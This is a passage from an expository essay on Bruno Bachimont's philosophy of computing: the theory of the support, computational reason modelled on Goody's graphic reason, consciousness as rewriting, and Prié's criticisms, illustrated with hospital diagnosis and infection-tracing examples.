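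Suppose a program detects infarctions through a pattern in electrocardiograms that no cardiologist can describe. It fails the revised Turing test, however often it is right. Bachimont could class it with ordinary computing, next to the laboratory's electrolyte calculations, and let doctors use it as an instrument. But unlike those calculations, the pattern does not rest on confirmed laws, so doctors would have to trust the program on its record alone. Bachimont's division between scientific and phenomenological knowledge leaves no obvious place for such a program, and a hospital that rejected it for being unrecognisable might let patients die.

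Still, recognition helps doctors judge whether the patient in front of them is an exception, which they can't learn from a record of how often the program is right. The doctor in the invented example could spot the inflammation because the program displayed its reasons and the doctor could see what was missing. So the test is better for deciding whether to follow advice about one patient than for deciding whether a program is accurate enough to install.

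In 2004, Bachimont gave up part of the original plan. He conceded that the formal model a designer needs is unsuitable for users, who interpret things in context and want simple representations. He wrote that an imprecise ontology was useless and a precise one was too complicated to use. Words could not define some concepts, such as the timbre of a musical sound, which people have to hear.

Bachimont took up Rastier's suggestion that engineers should build anthologies rather than ontologies. The formal structure would lead users to documents and examples, which they would interpret for themselves. For chest pain, the program might bring up a guideline and the records of similar patients, and the doctor could always reject the connection. If someone had included the record of a painless infarction in a patient with diabetes, it might correct the mistake that the doctors and the engineer shared.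 He also warned that users would have less reason to trust a system that hid how it brought information together, and suggested that the system should show them how it did this.

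## How can a calculation give people new knowledge?

A program like the one for chest pain can remind a doctor of a sign they overlooked. Bachimont also wanted to explain how a calculation could lead people to ideas that nobody had before. According to Ferri, he argued in the second half of the 1996 thesis that computing is a natural science whose material object is calculation, and that people gain knowledge only by interpreting a material inscription. Together, these claims make calculation a new support for knowledge. If calculation is material, people can inscribe what they know in it, much as they do on paper, and running the inscription on a computer can give them something new to interpret.

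Prié (2011), in *Vers une phénoménologie des inscriptions numériques*, reports that Bachimont's writings of 1996 treat the study of algorithms as a physics of calculation. Programmers choose a program's rules but not what follows from them. For example, no program can sort a thousand shuffled names with only ten comparisons. That limit is mathematical, though, so it holds whatever the machine is made of. Bachimont (2021), in *La complexité herméneutique à l'épreuve du calcul*, wrote that calculation does not depend on which matter carries it out. Calculation is therefore material only in that it has to happen in some matter and take some time.

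That is enough for calculation to carry inscriptions, but it doesn't explain why people would learn anything new from them. Copying a medical textbook from paper to disk, for example, adds nothing to medical knowledge. Bachimont also needed the premise that a support affects what people can understand from it. He developed this premise as the theory of the support, which, according to Ferri, became the foundation of material hermeneutics.

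The phrase "material hermeneutics" has another use, associated with the Hungarian-born philologist Peter Szondi. As Romele (2016) explains in *Herméneutique du digital*, Szondi wanted interpreters to put texts back into their history and to respect what kind of text they were reading. For Szondi, the material is the literature itself, so a hymn calls for a different reading from a novel. Bachimont used "material" to mean the paper, the ink or the computer's memory, and he applied the idea to all knowledge. Romele thinks Szondi was limited because he never practised material hermeneutics outside philology.

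### The theory of the support

Bachimont's central thesis in 2004 was that the physical properties of an inscription's substrate and format condition how people can understand it. The substrate is the material, such as the paper of a bound book or a scroll, and the format is the kind of mark, such as letters or pictograms. A reader can keep a finger in one page of a book while turning to another, which makes it easier to notice that two passages disagree. Making the same comparison in a scroll takes a lot of rolling. Bachimont chose "condition" because he did not think these properties determine what people think. He placed his theory between technological determinism and the view that technology does not change thought.

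Klinkenberg and Polis (2023), who are working on a general theory of writing, similarly argue that the support affects the meaning of a whole text, the spelling conventions people follow, and the choice and arrangement of signs.

The theory applies less well to computers than to books. A file reads the same from a magnetic disk as from a memory chip, so the substrate hardly matters to the reader. Almost all the influence must come from the format, in particular the division of a text or image into units that a program can rearrange. Prié found the notion of a material support rather vague, and observed that Bachimont's definition ultimately relies on substrate and format.

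Bachimont added six further theses. The first broadly defines knowledge as the capacity to perform an action in order to reach a goal, whether hammering a nail or proving a theorem. He defined a technical object as one whose material structure prescribes actions, by making some easier and more obvious than others. His example was a pair of electric shears that forces the user to keep both hands on the handle. The user no longer has to remember to keep their fingers away from the blades, so Bachimont regarded the shears as a material inscription of that knowledge. He distinguished instruments, which guide work on things, from semiotic inscriptions, such as a written page, which guide the reformulation of representations. The other theses concern the technical origin of knowledge and the nature of thought and consciousness.

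### Does all knowledge have a technical origin?

Bachimont argued that all knowledge depends on technology. Someone who hits a target once by luck does not know how to hit it, so knowledge is a power to repeat an action. To repeat an action, a person needs a memory of it, and that memory needs a material structure to make it last. A material structure that prescribes the repetition of an action is, by definition, technical.

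But someone who whistles a tune from memory uses no tool, and the structure that lasts is in their nervous system. Bachimont saw this and accepted that his argument amounts to treating a person's own body as a technical object. By these definitions, a newborn baby that can suck to get milk has knowledge, and its mouth is a technical object. If the body counts as a technical object, the conclusion follows, but it is much weaker than it sounds. It means that knowledge needs a lasting physical basis, which Newell and Pylyshyn also believed, not that people need writing, tools or anything else they have made in order to know something.

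Bachimont had reasons for classing bodies with tools. A pianist's body retains a piece of music, and a blind person feels the ground at the tip of a cane, not in the hand. These examples show that bodies and tools can do similar work and that the boundary between them can move, but not that a body without tools is already a tool.

Bachimont also held that surroundings are technical only for someone who uses them that way. The handle of the shears prescribes nothing to a person who has no idea what shears are for. But then people must already know something before they can learn from an object, so the object cannot be the sole origin of their knowledge. Bachimont responded with an idea from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, that some relations form the things they relate. On this view, knowledge and its inscriptions bring each other into being. That is plausible for grammar and writing,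 but it is a historical claim, so each case needs evidence beyond definitions.

Ferri calls the thesis a masterly demonstration of its two claims. In 2004, Bachimont more modestly described his propositions as a systematic body of hypotheses, which he expected later work in philosophy, communication studies and computing to confirm, refute or modify.

Bachimont had a better argument, which started from Kant's account of how the mind puts an experience together. To hear a melody, a listener has to take in the notes as a group, remember the earlier ones as the later ones arrive, and unite them according to a rule, which Kant called a concept. Kant thought the mind did all this, using basic structures that never change. Bachimont pointed out that tools can do part of this. A written page shows all at once the words a speaker said one at a time, and a recording repeats sounds but leaves some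 of them out. Because people make different tools in different periods, what they can think also changes over time.

Here Bachimont was following Bernard Stiegler, the philosopher on his jury. He credited Stiegler with the idea that technology is part of human nature. People make technology, and it shapes them in turn. Stiegler used the term "tertiary retentions" for objects that carry the memory of earlier people and their practices, and that later people have to learn to use. Prié places both men in what he calls the Compiègne school, centred on a laboratory Stiegler founded in 1993.

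The argument from Kant requires only that some tools combine things in ways that people cannot unaided. It does not need the premise that the body is a tool.

### Thinking as rewriting

Bachimont still had to explain what the person contributes. In 2004 he restated a conclusion that he credited to the thesis, that consciousness has no interior and consists only in rewriting one inscription as another. "To think is to write oneself", he wrote. Suppose a doctor reads "infarction suspected" on a screen. On Bachimont's account, the doctor rewrites the words on their own body as a memory, and may then rewrite the memory as a note in the patient's file. The bodily inscription is private, but it is as external to consciousness as the screen is. Bachimont compared such inscriptions to palimpsests, parchments that were scraped clean and written on again, because a living body keeps changing what it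 retains.

He contrasted this with the American philosopher Jerry Fodor's language of thought. For Fodor, people think in an inner language with its own vocabulary and syntax, and spoken words get their meaning from its terms. Like Pylyshyn, Fodor required differences in meaning to appear as differences in form, so a computer that manipulated the right forms could be thinking. Bachimont denied that bodily inscriptions were a language, or that they were in the mind. The doctor may rewrite a memory as a reason for treatment when working in the emergency room, and rewrite the same memory as an example for students when lecturing. On this view, an inscription has as many possible meanings as there are ways of rewriting it in context.

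Fodor's theory explains why anyone who can think that the nurse called the doctor can also think that the doctor called the nurse. If thoughts have a syntax, the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. Bachimont's theory leaves this ability unexplained, and he would have to account for it through bodily inscriptions that have no syntax of their own.

A bigger problem is that computers rewrite inscriptions too. Ferri (2020), in *De la raison graphique à la raison computationnelle*, describes how Turing's abstract machine works. It has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each instruction has five parts:

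(*S*₁, *q*ᵢ, *S*₂, *D*, *q*ⱼ)

If the head of a Turing machine is in state *q*ᵢ and reads the symbol *S*₁, it replaces that symbol with *S*₂, moves one square in direction *D* and goes into state *q*ⱼ. Turing modelled the machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and Bachimont described computing as a kind of writing that writes itself. To distinguish thought from computing, he specified that consciousness rewrites by interpretation, not by mechanism. But he had also defined interpretation as rewriting, so the distinction needed further support, which he tried to provide in 2021.

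### From lists to programs

"Computational reason" was Bachimont's name for the ways of thinking he expected computers to encourage. He modelled it on "graphic reason", a concept from the British anthropologist Jack Goody, who studied what writing did for thought. Written words, unlike spoken ones, stay side by side, so someone who lists the Latin forms *rosa*, *rosam* and *rosae* can see a pattern in their endings. People could write these forms down without the concept of a declension, and doing so helped them form it. For Bachimont, this was how a support could produce new knowledge.

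A table combines two lists, as rows and columns, and an empty cell leads people to ask what belongs in it. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his table of the elements and predicted what would fill them. He predicted gallium in 1871, and a French chemist found it in 1875. Gallium is a better example than uranium, which Bachimont and Ferri both use, because chemists had known about uranium since 1789. Goody's third structure was the formula, which lets people reason from the form of signs without attending to their meaning. Bachimont saw computing as a descendant of the formula, by way of Hilbert and Turing.

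Writing turns time into space, because it sets out on a page what a speaker said in sequence. A program turns space into time, because a computer carries out the written instructions one after another. Bachimont thought that the main thing this added was systematic exploration, in which a program goes through every possibility in some range and tests each one. He proposed three structures to correspond to Goody's:

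| Writing | Computing | What the computing structure adds |
|---|---|---|
| List | Program | It specifies a systematic path through the possibilities |
| Table | Network | Its cells can communicate with one another |
| Formula | Layer | People can ignore the calculations underneath |

Suppose a hospital wants to know how an infection spread. A nurse makes a table with a row for each patient, a column for each day and the patient's ward in each cell. The table shows that patients A and B shared a ward on Monday, and that B and C shared another on Wednesday. A and C never met, but A could have infected C through B. The infection could not have passed from C to A through B, because B met A before meeting C.

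With three patients, anyone can work this out from the table. With 2,000 patients and 30 days, the table has 60,000 cells, too many for anyone to follow all the chains by eye. A program can treat the table as a network of contacts and follow every chain that runs forward in time. It might show that most of the chains between infected patients go through one recovery room that nobody had suspected. An epidemiologist can work with patients, rooms and contacts without thinking about the bits the machine is moving, which is what Bachimont meant by a layer.

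The records already implied that the chains met in this room, but nobody knew it. Once the epidemiologist interprets the output, people know it and can form a hypothesis, perhaps that staff are not cleaning some piece of equipment properly. This fits Bachimont's theory well, because the calculation has brought together information that people could not hold in mind together by themselves.

It is less clear that this is a new kind of reason. A team of clerks with enough time could follow the same chains on paper. Bachimont wrote that for graphic reason a network is a labyrinth in which people get lost, but the mathematician Leonhard Euler analysed one without a computer in the eighteenth century, when he proved that no walk could cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once. Ferri emphasises the continuity and describes computational reason as graphic reason set in motion by a support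 that calculates. Bachimont called the idea of computational reason a conjecture and a programme, not a result. Still, even a difference of degree can change what people can find out, because a hospital with an outbreak can't use a search that would take the clerks fifty years.

Bachimont also warned in 2004 that calculation can produce results people do not understand. A result does not show how a machine arrived at it, just as the number 5 does not show whether someone added 2 and 3 or 4 and 1. The French critic Roland Barthes had written that anyone looking at a photograph supposes "that has been". Bachimont thought the equivalent for anything digital was "that has been manipulated". If the program gave only the name of the recovery room, the epidemiologist could not tell a real pattern from a mistyped ward number.

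### Why computer symbols are not signs

In his 2021 article, Bachimont argued that the units a computer manipulates, such as characters or pixels, are not signs, because they are meaningless and a sign refers to something other than itself. He distinguished them from the units a reader finds meaningful, and saw no reason why the two should coincide. For example, the letters "MI" in a patient's file can stand for myocardial infarction or mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. A program can often use the neighbouring words to choose the right meaning, but Bachimont held that even a very large database only approximates a reader's grasp of context, because the reader may draw on context that is not in it.

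He used this to distinguish a person's rewriting from a machine's. Drawing on Rastier, he described people as acting on what is near, perceiving what is at a distance and being able to move towards it, and talking about what is absent. For a machine, everything is data in memory. Engineers can give it the context of a text only by turning that context into more data, which have a context of their own, so Bachimont concluded that there is no text for a machine.

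Bachimont considered the reply that a brain also has only data from the senses. He answered that people encounter one another directly in a shared world, whereas a machine could only infer that someone else was there. He acknowledged that one can always deny this. His answer describes how people experience one another, and anyone who doubts that such a description can settle what a machine lacks will want a further argument.

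Bachimont's account of new knowledge does not depend on which side of that dispute is right. He values calculation because it ignores meaning, and so can produce combinations that people would not have reached by interpretation. People then have to treat the results as texts and discuss what they could mean, and he warned against doing this lazily. In the hospital, staff would have to decide whether the recovery room spread the infection or was just where most patients went after surgery.

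Their interpretation may also change what they are studying. If they start sending patients to another room, the old pattern of contacts ends and the program's model becomes out of date. Bachimont called this hermeneutic complexity, and thought it would arise in any system whose members act on their own interpretation of it.

### Criticism from a fellow engineer

Prié works on software that lets people annotate films or examine the traces of their own activity, and he studied the theory closely because he hoped to use it. He thought it was fundamentally right, particularly about the importance of the support and about consciousness as a process, but so abstract that it might be hard to find convincing general examples. He also noticed that Bachimont sometimes wrote about technical objects in the narrow sense of tools for intellectual work and sometimes in a sense wide enough to cover all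 human activity. The argument about the body depends on the wide sense, though the narrow one is enough for the examples of lists and programs.

Prié mainly objected that Bachimont described an abstract consciousness meeting an inscription, rather than a person in the middle of a task. A film critic who annotates a film also cuts, moves and labels things, and may place three clips side by side to compare them. For the critic, these clips form a group, even if the program stores them separately. Prié proposed the term "informational structure" for a digital inscription that someone is working with at a given time through a given instrument, whether or not the system identifies it as a unit. Designers could use this concept to ask which inscriptions matter to a user at a particular moment, a question the theory of the support does little to help them answer.

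Bachimont was one of the three official assessors of Prié's work. Prié thanked him for his interest in the proposals and admitted to making a few pointed criticisms of the theory. In his 2021 article, Bachimont does not cite Prié, but he comes somewhat closer to Prié's position by describing interpreters as living beings who have to respond to a situation. He writes much less about what people do with a particular tool as they work.
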